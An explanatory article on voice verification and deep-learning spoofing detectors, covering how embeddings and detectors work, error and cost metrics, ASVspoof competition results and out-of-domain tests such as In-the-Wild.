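# Can deep-learning spoofing detectors for voice verification be trusted outside their test conditions?

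## Voice verification, spoofing detectors and how their errors are counted

Automatic speaker verification software accepts or rejects a claimed identity by comparing a voice sample with one the real person supplied earlier. Banks, call centres and public agencies use it to admit callers without a password or security questions. A voice is a biometric, like a fingerprint, because people differ in the shape of their vocal tract and nasal passage, the air pressure from their lungs and their intonation.

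Voice cloning has weakened voice verification, and many operators now add a second model, called a spoofing detector. It separates bona fide speech, spoken by a live person, from spoofed speech, which someone has synthesised, converted from another voice or replayed to pass as the customer. It is also called a countermeasure, a presentation attack detector or an audio deepfake detector.

Current detectors are deep neural networks. Their error rates are very low on recordings from the same sources as their training data but often rise steeply on speech from elsewhere, and nobody can tell from the network why a given call got its score. Any institution that installs a detector will use it against cloning tools that did not exist when it was built, so good laboratory results are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. Errors can let a fraudster take over an account or lock a genuine customer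 out of their own money, perhaps only because of a cold or a bad line.

### From a voice to a yes or no

To build a voice verifier, engineers first train a neural network to tell apart the speakers in a large collection of recordings. For *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained their verifier on VoxCeleb, a public collection of over a million utterances. In the usual design, described in *Spoofing-robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (Ge, 2024), the network computes features for short frames of sound, a pooling layer merges the frames into one description of the whole utterance, and a last projection turns this description into a fixed-length list of numbers called the speaker embedding. Training moves embeddings of the same person closer together and embeddings of different people further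 apart.

A new customer then enrols by speaking for a while, and the system stores the resulting embedding $e$. When somebody later calls and claims to be that customer, the same network turns the call into an embedding $t$, and the system compares the two, typically by cosine similarity:

$$s = \frac{e \cdot t}{\lVert e\rVert \, \lVert t\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses three. Suppose a customer's stored embedding is (2, 1, 2) and the embedding from their call is (1, 2, 2). Both vectors have length 3 and their dot product is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so their similarity is 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89. A stranger whose call gives (2, −2, 1) scores 4/9, or about 0.44. A system with a threshold of 0.6 would accept the customer and reject the stranger.

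Hong and colleagues set the threshold so that the verifier accepted an impostor in 0.01% of attempts, which they describe as standard practice where compliance is critical. The impostors in this kind of calibration are recordings of other real people speaking in their own voices, compared with the customer's enrolment. Researchers call them zero-effort impostors. They are convenient because any collection with many speakers supplies huge numbers of them. But the 0.01% then measures how often two different people happen to have similar embeddings, not how often the verifier would accept a caller who has a recording of the customer and some software.

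### Synthesis, conversion and replay

The oldest way to impersonate a voice, mimicry, turns out to be a poor attack. Das, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *The Attacker's Perspective on Automatic Speaker Verification*, report that impersonators exaggerate accent, rhythm and choice of words, whereas verifiers mostly work from finer spectral detail. Machines do better, in three ways:

- Speech synthesis, or text-to-speech, produces speech in the target's voice from typed text.
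- Voice conversion takes the attacker's own speech and keeps the words while changing the speaker.
- Replay plays back a recording of the customer.

Replaying a recording takes no skill, and because the recording contains the customer's real voice, a verifier without a spoofing detector has no basis for rejecting it. But replay is inflexible. If the system requires a fixed passphrase, the attacker needs a recording of exactly those words, while an attacker using synthesis only needs to know them. Good replay equipment in a quiet room leaves few traces, and Das and colleagues point out that no detector that works on the signal can catch a replay that is digitally indistinguishable from live speech.

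A good clone passes the verifier mainly because the databases used for training verifiers typically contain only genuine speech, as Ge explains. The network learns whatever helps to tell speakers apart, but its training doesn't teach it to distinguish real speech from synthetic speech. Many synthesis tools also now steer their output with a numerical description of the target speaker that is similar to a speaker embedding, and sometimes is one, as Das and colleagues observe. An attacker with such a tool comes close to optimising the quantity that the verifier measures, without needing access to the verifier.

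Raising the similarity threshold is a poor way to stop voice clones. Hong and colleagues report that two genuine recordings of one person usually score 0.6 to 0.8. Clones from the three open-source tools they tried averaged between 0.56 and 0.68, and between 43% and 83% of them passed. Because the two ranges overlap, a threshold high enough to stop most of the better clones would also reject a good share of real customers. Separating the two groups requires another signal, which the spoofing detector is meant to provide.

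### Inside a typical detector

Most detectors have a front end that turns sound into features and a classifier that uses those features to judge whether speech is genuine or spoofed (Li, Ahmadiadli and Zhang, 2024, *Audio Anti-Spoofing Detection*). One much-used design, which Tak, Todisco and colleagues (2022) describe in *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0*, combines XLS-R, a large speech model from Meta, with a classifier named AASIST. Hong and colleagues still chose this design as their state-of-the-art detector in January 2026, and *SpAArSIST* (June 2026) presents a slimmed-down version of AASIST.

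XLS-R is a self-supervised front end, which means that it learned from audio without labels. Babu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *XLS-R*, trained it on 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages. The network divides a recording into overlapping frames of 25 milliseconds, one every 20 milliseconds, and training hides runs of ten frames. For each hidden frame the network computes a guess $c_t$ from the surrounding sound and has to match it to the true frame's code $q_t$ among 100 decoys taken from other hidden frames. The training loss, leaving out constants, is

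$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t))}{\sum_{\tilde q} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde q))}$$

where sim is again cosine similarity and the sum runs over the candidates. The loss shrinks as the guess gets closer to the true frame than to the decoys, and a network that does this well has absorbed a great deal about how speech sounds from one moment to the next. The mixture of speech matters for anyone thinking of call centres. Some 372,000 of the hours come from the European Parliament, and only about 1,000 are telephone conversations.

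This first stage used no fake speech. Tak and colleagues then made a detector by fine-tuning XLS-R and AASIST together on labelled genuine and spoofed examples from the training set of ASVspoof 2019, a public competition in spoofing detection. Six synthesis and conversion algorithms had produced the spoofed examples, so everything the detector learned about the difference between real and fake speech came from those algorithms' output and the genuine recordings in the training set.

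A call then passes through the finished detector in these steps.

1. The system cuts the recording, or repeats it, to about four seconds (64,600 samples).
2. XLS-R turns the clip into 201 frames with 1,024 numbers each, and a further layer reduces the 1,024 to 128.
3. A stack of convolutional layers condenses the result into a grid with 42 rows of features and 67 steps in time.
4. AASIST builds two graphs from the grid. The nodes of one stand for points in time and those of the other for rows of features. Attention weights, which the network computes afresh for every clip, set how strongly each node draws on each other node. A pooling step keeps the half of the nodes that score highest.
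5. AASIST joins the two graphs into one with 54 nodes, plus a "stack node" that collects information from all the others. Two parallel branches process the joint graph, and the network keeps the larger value from either branch at each position.
6. The maximum and average of the remaining nodes, together with the stack node, feed a last layer with two outputs, one for bona fide and one for spoofed.

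According to *AASIST* (Jung, Heo and colleagues, 2021), the detector uses two graphs because some synthesis methods leave traces at particular frequencies and others leave them in timing, so it needs to be able to concentrate on either. The two branches are meant to specialise in different traces.

The detector outputs a single score, by convention higher for speech that seems genuine, and the operator compares it with a second threshold. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues, 2020) treats the detector as a gate in front of the verifier, so a call that fails the detector never reaches the verifier, and a call that passes must still match the enrolled voice. Other designs run both models at once and combine their scores, or train one network for both tasks.

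Under any of these designs, the system receives calls from true customers, live impostors and people using cloned voices, and it should admit only the true customers. The detector is responsible for rejecting clones, but it has no basis for rejecting a real human voice, so the verifier has to reject live impostors. If the detector acts as a gate and turns away a real customer, the verifier cannot correct the error.

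### Counting the errors

A detector errs by accepting a fake (false acceptance) or by rejecting genuine speech (false rejection). Engineers call the same errors false alarms and misses. Suppose a detector gives these scores to ten genuine callers and ten fakes:

| Caller | Scores |
|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.33, 0.43, 0.54, 0.63, 0.69, 0.83, 0.87, 0.90, 0.94, 0.97 |
| Fake | 0.04, 0.08, 0.13, 0.17, 0.21, 0.26, 0.37, 0.48, 0.58, 0.74 |

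The system accepts every caller who scores above the threshold. At 0.40, three fakes get through (0.48, 0.58 and 0.74) and one genuine caller does not (0.33). Moving the threshold trades one error for the other:

| Threshold | Fakes accepted | Genuine callers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.40 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.60 | 10% | 30% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 50% |

At a threshold of 0.50, both rates are 20%. This shared value is the equal error rate (EER), which most papers on spoofing detection report. Researchers can use it to compare detectors quickly without agreeing on a threshold, and it does not depend on how many genuine and fake clips the test set contains.

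The equal error rate (EER) is less useful for running a system, because hardly any operator wants to reject real customers at the same rate as it admits attackers. Kinnunen and colleagues imagine a bank where 99% of login attempts come from real account holders. Suppose that bank used a detector with an EER of 1%, set at the equal-error threshold, and received 100,000 calls. The detector would stop 990 of the 1,000 attackers and admit 10, but it would also turn away 990 of the 99,000 customers. Half of its alarms would therefore concern honest people, even though an EER of 1% sounds excellent.

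The EER also assumes a threshold that operators don't have in practice. Evaluators find the crossing point after the test, using the correct answers, while an operator sets the threshold in advance and applies it in conditions that may differ. Suppose a change of telephone equipment lowers every score in the example by 0.2. Genuine callers and fakes keep their order, so the EER stays at 20%. But a bank still using the threshold of 0.50 now rejects five genuine callers in ten instead of two. A published EER on unfamiliar speech can therefore make a detector look better than it would have performed with a threshold set on the old data.

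### Putting a price on each error

Speaker verification research dealt with the first of these problems long ago, by adding up costs. The US standards institute NIST has used a detection cost function in its evaluations since 1996, and *t-DCF* (2018) extended the idea to spoofing. The name stands for tandem detection cost function, tandem because it scores the detector and the verifier as one system. In the version of Kinnunen and colleagues it has one term for each kind of caller:

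$$C_{\text{miss}}\,\pi_{\text{tar}}\,P_{\text{miss}} \;+\; C_{\text{fa}}\,\pi_{\text{non}}\,P_{\text{fa}} \;+\; C_{\text{fa,spoof}}\,\pi_{\text{spoof}}\,P_{\text{fa,spoof}}$$

Each term multiplies the penalty for an error ($C$) by the expected share of that type of caller ($\pi$) and by how often the system gets them wrong ($P$). The three terms cover customers turned away, ordinary impostors admitted and fakes admitted. The evaluator states the penalties and shares in advance. They express a judgement about the application, and a different bank may choose different ones.

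We can apply two sets of illustrative values from *a-DCF* (Shim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) to the detector from the tables. In both, admitting a fraudster counts ten times as heavily as refusing a customer, but fakes make up 5% of calls in one and 1% in the other. For simplicity, we assume that the verifier makes no mistakes with live callers and accepts every fake that reaches it.

| Threshold | Cost, 5% fakes | Cost, 1% fakes |
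|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.40 | 0.244 | 0.128 |
| 0.50 (equal error) | 0.288 | 0.216 |
| 0.60 | 0.332 | 0.304 |
| 0.80 | 0.470 | 0.490 |
| No detector | 0.500 | 0.100 |

With 5% fakes, using the detector costs less than having none at any of these thresholds. With 1% fakes, running it at the equal-error threshold costs more than twice as much as having no detector, because it refuses many customers and stops few frauds. At a threshold of 0.30, the same model still costs less than having none. The EER is 20% in every case, so it doesn't reflect these differences. A bank that fears large losses would set the cost of fraud well above ten, and a high enough cost raises the best threshold again.

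Published figures are usually the system's cost divided by that of a trivial system that accepts everyone or rejects everyone, whichever has the lower cost. Kinnunen and colleagues compare these two trivial systems to a door lock that opens with any key and one that opens with none. A value of 1 means that the system is no better than the trivial one.

The t-DCF calculates the error rates of the combined system from those of the detector and the verifier. If the detector accepts 5% of clones and the verifier accepts 60%, the combined system accepts 3%, assuming their errors are independent. If the clones that get past the detector are also the best likenesses, the true figure could be as high as 5%. The calculation also assumes that the detector and verifier are separate models and that both must accept a voice sample.

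The architecture-agnostic detection cost function (a-DCF) of Shim and colleagues keeps the three terms but measures the error rates directly on the whole system's final score, whatever its architecture, so it needs no assumption of independence. The organisers of ASVspoof 5, a later edition of the competition, made it the primary metric in one of their two main tracks. *Optimizing a-DCF for Spoofing-Robust Speaker Verification* (2024) trains a system to minimise it.

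An experiment by Shim and colleagues shows how much a threshold can affect error rates. They placed a verifier in front of an AASIST detector and changed only the verifier's threshold, from 0.5 to 0.05. The EER against fakes changed little, from 0.91% to 0.65%, but the EER against ordinary impostors rose from 0.74% to 44.45%, close to chance. This is probably because the lax verifier let live impostors through to the detector, which, as described above, is meant to accept live speech. Readers will also meet an EER that pools impostors and fakes into a single group, which Shim and colleagues strongly discourage because it changes with the proportion of each in the test set.

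### Why "black box" matters here

A black box is a model whose outputs anyone can observe but whose parameters don't show why it produced them. A spoofing detector is a black box in this sense, even to engineers who have all its parameters. Papers on attacks use the term differently, for cases where the attacker sees only a system's outputs.

Size explains part of this. AASIST on its own has 297,000 parameters, while the smallest XLS-R has 300 million, and the front end seems to account for most of the accuracy. On the ASVspoof 2021 test of speech sent over telephone channels, Tak and colleagues cut the EER from 7.65% to 0.82% by replacing a simple bank of learned filters with XLS-R. When they then reduced the classifier to a few plain layers, the EER rose only to 1.19%.

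In the original AASIST, a node in the classifier's graphs corresponded to a band of frequencies. When XLS-R supplies the input, the rows of the grid are learned features with no fixed acoustic meaning, so an engineer could look up which nodes received the most weight but could not match them to particular sounds. Ge says that even the basic question of which parts of a recording most influence the score remains open.

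Opacity is acceptable in many speech technologies. Dictation software is as opaque as a spoofing detector, but its users can see and correct wrong words, and nobody searches for sentences it mishears. In fraud prevention, a fake voice that gets through looks like any other successful login until the customer notices that money is missing, so the operator cannot easily count false acceptances. Attackers can also try one cloning tool after another and keep whichever works. Without knowing the reasons behind the detector's scores, the operator cannot tell in advance which tool that will be.

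The customer is no better off. Staff can confirm to the genuine caller in the example that she scored 0.43 against a threshold of 0.50, but they can't tell her why or suggest what to do differently when she calls again.

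## What public competitions have measured

Many of the published error rates for spoofing detectors come from one series of competitions, ASVspoof. Researchers started it after a conference session in 2013, held the first round in 2015 and have completed five rounds. People who never entered also use its recordings. According to Li and colleagues, developers typically train a detector on the 2019 data and test it on the 2021 data.

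The organisers start from recordings of real people reading aloud, and contributors fake the same voices with speech synthesis and voice conversion tools. Each tool, or variant of a tool, counts as one "attack". The organisers then split the material into a training set, a development set for tuning and an evaluation set, with different speakers in each. Many of the attacks in the evaluation set do not appear in the other two sets. Entrants receive the correct labels for the training and development clips only. They run their detectors on the evaluation clips and submit one score per clip. The organisers compute the error rates and rank the entries. Until 2021, entrants could train only on speech that the organisers had specified, so no entrant had the advantage of more training data.

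| Round | What was new |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Synthesised and converted speech from 10 algorithms |
| 2017 | Replayed recordings |
| 2019 | Neural synthesis, replay in simulated rooms, scoring together with a verifier |
| 2021 | Telephone transmission, replay in real rooms, compressed online media |
| ASVspoof 5 (2024) | Crowdsourced speech, adversarial filters, neural compression, outside pretraining |

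### From clean recordings to telephone lines

The synthesis and conversion tests of 2015 and 2019 used clean studio speech from one corpus, VCTK. Both are now easy for a detector trained on the same kind of speech. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri, 2025) reports that XLS-R, fine-tuned on the 2019 training set, had equal error rates of 0.43% on the 2015 evaluation set and 1.58% on the 2019 evaluation set.

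The 2017 round dealt only with replay and was much smaller, with a little over 18,000 utterances according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). In 2019 the organisers simulated the rooms in which attackers recorded and replayed speech, because simulation produced plenty of data cheaply. But Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *ASVspoof 2021* that the 2019 detectors generally did worse on replays in real rooms than on simulated ones.

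The 2021 round therefore moved closer to real use while leaving the training data as it was. Entrants had to train on the clean 2019 recordings and then face three kinds of audio that these did not contain. In the telephone track, the organisers sent the 2019 speakers and attacks through internet telephony, and in one condition from a mobile phone in Spain over the public network. The replay track used nine real rooms, although a good loudspeaker stood in for the live talker. The deepfake track imitated audio posted online. Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ASVspoof 2021*, published these results, in which a baseline is a reference detector that the organisers supplied for entrants to beat:

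| 2021 track | Best baseline (EER) | Best entry (EER) |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 9.26% | 1.32% |
| Replay in real rooms | 38.07% | 24.25% |
| Deepfake | 22.38% | 15.64% |

Telephone lines mainly hurt detectors whose developers had not prepared for them. In the survey by Li and colleagues, one model's EER rose from 1.06% on the clean 2019 test to 6.92% on the telephone version, which had the same speakers and attack algorithms. The best entrants in 2021 avoided most of that increase, and Tak and colleagues later reached 0.82% with XLS-R.

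Detectors did worse on replay, where even the best system misjudged about one clip in four. ASVspoof 5, the latest round, dropped the replay track, so it did not measure how well detectors catch a recording of the customer played into a phone.

### The 2021 deepfake track

This track had no verifier, and the organisers ranked entries by EER alone. For the evaluation set, they combined the 2019 evaluation clips with speech from other collections, which they did not name at the time. Li and colleagues identify these collections as the data from two voice conversion competitions in 2018 and 2020. More than 100 algorithms produced the fakes in the evaluation set, compared with six in the training set. The organisers compressed most of the clips as MP3, M4A or Ogg, and some in two of these formats in a row.

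For six weeks entrants could submit up to three times a day and see their score on a "progress" subset of 5,768 genuine and 53,557 fake clips. The best EER fell from 11.6% to 0.10%, or about six rejected genuine clips, and improved rapidly in the last nine days. Each team then had four days to make a single submission, which the organisers scored on the other 14,869 genuine and 519,059 fake clips. The best EER was 15.64%, or about 2,300 rejected genuine clips and 81,000 accepted fakes, and 12 of the 30 entries failed to beat the best baseline.

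Yamagishi and colleagues interpret the jump as a sign of overfitting to the progress subset. With three attempts a day, a team can keep any change that happens to help on those clips, even without seeing the answers. But the evaluation set also contained attacks, recording conditions and compression methods that the progress subset lacked. Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, attribute the jump to these differences and point out that the final error was higher than on the first day of the contest.

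The telephone track offers a rough way to weigh these explanations. Its entrants could also submit three times a day, and three of its seven transmission conditions appeared only in the evaluation set, yet the best cost (t-DCF) rose only from 0.18 to 0.22. Repeated submission and new codecs (methods of compressing speech for storage or transmission) therefore don't seem enough to cause a collapse. The deepfake track differed in having speech from other collections and many more attacks. In a later analysis compatible with this explanation, Liu and colleagues found that the detectors had some resilience to compression but did not generalise across source datasets. This is a problem for operators, because developers can prepare a detector for compression by running training clips through the expected codecs, but they have no way to imitate a cloning tool that nobody has released yet.

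The 15.64% figure is out of date. The XLS-R model that Lopez and colleagues trained on the 2019 data alone has an EER of 2.45% on the same evaluation set. They reduced this to 0.92% by distorting the training clips and adding fakes made with 28 vocoders, the programs that turn acoustic features into sound. The improved model still had an EER of 6.09% on a "hidden" subset that the organisers had kept out of the main ranking. Unlike the 2021 entrants, Lopez and colleagues had the answers and could compare variants of their model on the test data.

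### ASVspoof 5

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a new database for the contest's fifth round, with almost 2,000 people reading audiobooks in their own rooms with their own microphones. Earlier rounds had about 100 speakers. The organisers trimmed the silence from both ends of the evaluation clips because, in earlier data, the length of the silence had revealed which clips were fake (discussed in a later section).

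The organisers also changed how the fakes were made. One group of contributors built speech-synthesis systems, and the organisers trained stand-in detectors on the output. A second group cloned voices, tested the clones against those detectors and adjusted its tools based on the results. In earlier rounds, the organisers had checked only that the fakes fooled a voice-verification system.

The database has 32 attacks, with eight in training, eight in development and 16 in evaluation, and no overlap between the sets. Seven of the evaluation attacks are adversarial, made by passing existing fakes through a filter built to mislead a model. The Malafide filter targets the detector, and the Malacopula filter targets the verifier. The evaluation clips come in 12 transmission conditions, including no compression, narrowband telephone codecs and Encodec, which uses a neural network to compress and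 rebuild the sound.

Entrants could build a detector alone (Track 1) or a full system that also verifies the speaker (Track 2). In both tracks, a closed condition limited them to the supplied data, plus the VoxCeleb2 collection for the verifier. An open condition allowed models pretrained on outside speech that did not overlap with the evaluation data.

For Track 1 the organisers gave up the EER as the main measure in favour of a detection cost, with the same penalties and 5% share of fakes as in the first cost column of the previous section. After rescaling, the cost is

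$$1.9\,P_{\text{miss}} + P_{\text{fa}}$$

where $P_{\text{miss}}$ is the share of genuine clips rejected and $P_{\text{fa}}$ the share of fakes accepted. A detector that accepts everything scores 1. The ranking used each system's minimum cost, at whichever threshold turned out best on the evaluation data. Track 2 used the minimum a-DCF.

| | Best baseline | Best entry, closed | Best entry, open |
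|---|---|---|---|
| Track 1, minimum cost | 0.711 | 0.244 | 0.075 |
| Track 1, EER | 29.12% | 8.61% | 2.59% |
| Track 2, minimum a-DCF | 0.574 | 0.281 | 0.076 |

The best Track 1 baseline was AASIST without XLS-R, a design that had done well on earlier rounds. The organisers' verifier had an a-DCF of 0.681 with this detector and 0.687 with random guesses in its place, so the detector contributed practically nothing.

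Pretraining on outside data made the largest difference. The winning open entry averaged six models built on wav2vec 2.0, the family that includes XLS-R. The best open entry known to have used no pretrained model came 26th, with an EER of 9.18%. Averaging also helped, since the best single model in the open condition had an EER of 5.56%, compared with 2.59% for the winning entry. The single-model figure is the better benchmark for a bank that can run only one model per call.

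#### The attacks and codecs that did most damage

Pretraining changed which attacks were hardest to detect. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) analysed the better half of the entries in each condition. Without pretraining, the hardest attack was A19, which used MaryTTS, an old program that joins snippets of recorded speech, and the easiest were two recent neural cloning systems. These detectors had been trained on neural synthesis, which seems to be why the older technology was harder for them to detect. With pretraining, A19 became one of the easiest attacks. The hardest was A28, a ready-made copy of the cloning system YourTTS from a public toolkit, even though a version of YourTTS was among the development attacks. A28 had a minimum cost of 0.33.

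In ASVspoof 5, the adversarial attack Malafide made fakes considerably harder to detect in the closed condition, where systems could train only on the supplied data. Pretraining narrowed the gap, but adversarial attacks generally remained harder to detect than ordinary ones. Malacopula, an attack designed to fool speaker verification, had a greater effect in Track 2, as expected, because that track tested speaker verification as well as spoofing detection.

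Encodec, alone or after MP3, was the most damaging form of compression, followed by narrowband telephone codecs. Even the better open entries had a typical cost of 0.26 under Encodec, compared with less than 0.2 in the other conditions. Encodec matters less for call centres, and the organisers left it out of Track 2, which imitates telephony.

Lopez and colleagues found that an average EER hides which recordings cause these errors. One of their models, trained on 2019 speech and their own vocoder fakes, had an EER of 19.26% on the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set, yet it recognised the fakes from every attack almost perfectly. It failed on genuine speech that had been compressed. In a bank, such errors would mean rejecting genuine customers. Wang and colleagues (2026) add that neural codecs leave traces similar to those of vocoders, so a real voice sent through a neural codec may share the features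 that detectors look for in fakes.

#### Thresholds set in advance

The organisers also computed the cost at a threshold fixed before the evaluation. The winner of the open condition had a minimum cost of 0.075, but its actual cost at the fixed threshold was 1.000, the same as having no detector. Fourteen of the 34 open entries had an actual cost of exactly 1.

The cause was a mismatch between the scale of the scores and that of the fixed threshold. The threshold requires each score to be a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the recording is if the speech is genuine than if it is fake. With the organisers' costs, the threshold is −log 1.9, or about −0.64. The winning system produced scores between 0 and 1, so every clip passed. Wang and colleagues showed in 2026 that converting each score $y$ to $\log(y/(1-y))$ removes most of the problem. The same threshold then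 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.34, so clips that score lower fail.

The organisers encouraged teams to put their scores on the right scale but did not require it, so it would be unfair to call the winner useless on these grounds. The third-placed team did calibrate its scores, so its entry better shows how much performance is lost by choosing a threshold in advance. Its detection cost rose from 0.094 at the ideal threshold to 0.138 at the fixed one, an increase of almost half, even though the test speech came from the same collection of audiobooks as the training data. The increase would probably be larger for speech from a different source.

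### Scores since the contest

Several groups have since improved on the 2024 scores. Lopez and colleagues report 3.57% for a single model, the best of four training recipes they tried on the evaluation set; the worst gave 7.68%. The system in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reaches 3.60%. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), from a vendor, reports the lowest figures, with a minimum cost of 0.0036 (about a twentieth of the winning score) and an actual cost of 0.0064.

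If the vendor's result holds up, ASVspoof 5 is nearly solved as a test. But the later results are weaker evidence than contest entries, because the 2024 entrants had one submission, scored against labels they could not see. Anyone can now test a model on the evaluation set as often as they like, and no outside party has to confirm the score.

A good rank on one corpus is also a poor guide to performance on another, even within the ASVspoof series. After the contest, Wang and colleagues asked the teams behind the top five open entries to score samples from earlier rounds, and four agreed. Their EERs were between 3.3% and 4.3% on ASVspoof 5 clips, but 10.4% to 12.3% on the 2015 fakes and 16.3% to 26.6% on those of 2019. The XLS-R model of Lopez and colleagues stayed below 2% on the same two older test sets, but its training data came from the same studio corpus as the test. Three of the four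 contest systems also exceeded 10% on In-the-Wild, a collection of clips of public figures that the next section covers.

The ASVspoof organisers are planning further rounds. In the journal version of April 2026, they call for more languages, speakers and recording conditions, and say that future rankings may use measures that take the threshold into account. Other contests already cover some of what ASVspoof leaves out. For example, the Audio Deep Synthesis Detection challenges of 2022 and 2023 used Mandarin speech with background noise and clips that are only partly fake.

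### Reading a ranking as a buyer

Contests of this kind are good for comparing designs. When two teams train on the same speech and are tested on the same hidden clips, the difference in their scores comes from their methods or from chance. In the 2021 deepfake track, the gap between the top two teams was too small to be statistically significant. The organisers can also vary one thing at a time. They balanced speakers and attacks across the 2021 telephone conditions, so differences in scores between those conditions reflect the transmission. Because the evaluation attacks are new to the detector, a good score is at least some evidence that it can catch unfamiliar fakes.

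The error rate measured in these competitions does not estimate how often a detector will fail in service. The speakers in the databases are reading prepared text, not calling a bank, and even the 2021 telephone track sent quiet studio recordings down the line without adding noise.

Attackers in a contest stop adapting when the organisers freeze the data. In ASVspoof 5, they tuned their fakes against stand-in detectors such as AASIST and RawNet2, which were much weaker than the pretrained systems that won. The winners therefore achieved their low error rates on fakes tuned against weaker detectors than their own.

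Finally, contest scores average over attacks, but a fraudster can choose which one to use. In *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning*, the system with an overall EER of 3.60% has an EER of 0.48% on its easiest attack and 7.74% on A28, a YourTTS attack that the 2024 entrants also struggled to detect. A fraudster who downloads YourTTS therefore faces a detector with more than twice its overall error rate.

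## Tests on speech from sources the detector never saw

Contest organisers keep the evaluation attacks secret, but they usually take the genuine speech from the same collection as the training data. To test a detector on unfamiliar sources, researchers train it on one dataset and test it on another that different people recorded for a different purpose. They call test data from the training sources in-domain and data from other sources out-of-domain. Out-of-domain error rates range from below 1% to worse than guessing, and much of this variation comes from differences in training data.

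### In-the-Wild in 2022

Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022), in *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, built the best-known out-of-domain test set, In-the-Wild. They took 17.2 hours of fake speech in the voices of 58 politicians and celebrities from 219 video and audio files whose makers openly advertised them as deepfakes, such as one of Donald Trump reading from Star Wars. They also collected 20.7 hours of genuine speech from the same people, trying to match the style, emotion and background noise of the fakes. The average clip lasts 4.3 seconds.

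They also rebuilt twelve detector designs, none of which had a pretrained front end, and trained them on the 2019 ASVspoof data. They varied the input features and the clip length, and trained every version three times from different random starting values. These are some of the averages:

| Detector | EER, ASVspoof 2019 | EER, In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|
| RawGAT-ST | 1.2% | 37.2% |
| RawNet2 (four-second clips) | 4.4% | 33.9% |
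| RawPC | 3.1% | 45.7% |
| ResNet18 (log spectrogram) | 7.4% | 80.2% |

RawNet2 had the best result, an EER of 33.9%. ResNet18 did much worse than guessing, which gives an EER of 50%. It tended to give the fakes higher scores than the real recordings, so reversing its decisions would have produced a fairly good detector. ResNet18 had probably learned a shortcut, a cue that happens to separate real from fake in one dataset but fails elsewhere.

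Copies of a detector that perform almost identically in the laboratory can differ widely on outside speech, which is a risk for anyone who buys on laboratory results. One version of MesoInception had an EER of about 10% on the 2019 data in all three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. On In-the-Wild, its EER averaged 37.4%, with a standard deviation of 9.2 points.

Training on more data of the same kind did not help. When Müller and colleagues retrained RawNet2 with the 2019 evaluation clips included, which added 13 attacks, its EER on In-the-Wild was 33.1%. They suggest that the added clips made little difference because they come from the same studio corpus as the rest of the training data.

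### Where In-the-Wild stands now

Pretrained front ends have removed most of that gap, even with the same training speech. In *Domain-Adaptive Dual-Gating Mixture of Experts for Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained detectors only on the 2019 data. XLS-R with AASIST had an EER of 10.46% on In-the-Wild, and a version with an extra module that sends each clip to specialised normalisation layers had 6.35%.

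Detectors trained on more varied fakes do better still. The model from Lopez and colleagues described in the previous section, which added fakes from 28 vocoders to the 2019 data, had an EER of 2.12% on In-the-Wild. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, report 3.14% on In-the-Wild, the hardest of five test sets for their model, and an average of 1.51% over all five. They started from Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio, and trained it on SpeechFake, a collection of English and Chinese speech with fakes from 30 open-source tools and 10 commercial services. The training portion has 75,708 genuine clips and 633,354 fakes.

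Cui and colleagues added two techniques. A routing module chooses how strongly to compress each clip's features, and during training the system distorts each clip's upper frequencies in whatever way most misleads the detector. Even without either technique, the same Whisper model had an EER of 4.36% on In-the-Wild, whereas Lopez and colleagues got 25.70% from a larger Whisper model trained on the 2019 data. The set-ups differ in other ways too, but the training data seem to matter more here than the new techniques.

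A good score on In-the-Wild does not guarantee a good score elsewhere:

| Detector | Training data | In-the-Wild | Another outside set |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R with AASIST | ASVspoof 2019 | 10.5% | 27.7% (ADD 2023) |
| Qin and colleagues | ASVspoof 2019 | 6.4% | 23.9% (ADD 2023) |
| Lopez and colleagues | ASVspoof 2019, 28 vocoders | 2.1% | 13.3% (M-AILABS and MLAAD) |
| Cui and colleagues | SpeechFake | 3.1% | 1.9% (ADD 2022) |

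The ADD sets are in Mandarin, and MLAAD contains fakes in many languages. The first two detectors were trained on fakes only in English, while the model of Cui and colleagues was also trained on Chinese, which probably explains part of its advantage.

Cui and colleagues list results for 25 other systems from a public leaderboard. One of them, MoLEx, has an EER of 0.03% on In-the-Wild and 31.94% on the ADD 2022 set. Many of these systems were trained on different data, or their developers did not disclose the training data. In-the-Wild has been free to download since 2022 and could have been used to train a system whose data is undisclosed, so a very low EER on it is weak evidence that such a system can handle unfamiliar speech.

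Researchers have also begun to use In-the-Wild to tune their detectors, though not to train them. Lopez and colleagues chose which of their models to develop further partly by how well the models did on In-the-Wild. Qin and colleagues compared five settings of their routing module on their test sets, with EERs on In-the-Wild between 6.35% and 8.70%, and reported the best setting as their main result. Neither practice is improper in research, but an operator facing new speech can't know in advance which setting will work best.

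### Cloned customers against a verifier and a detector

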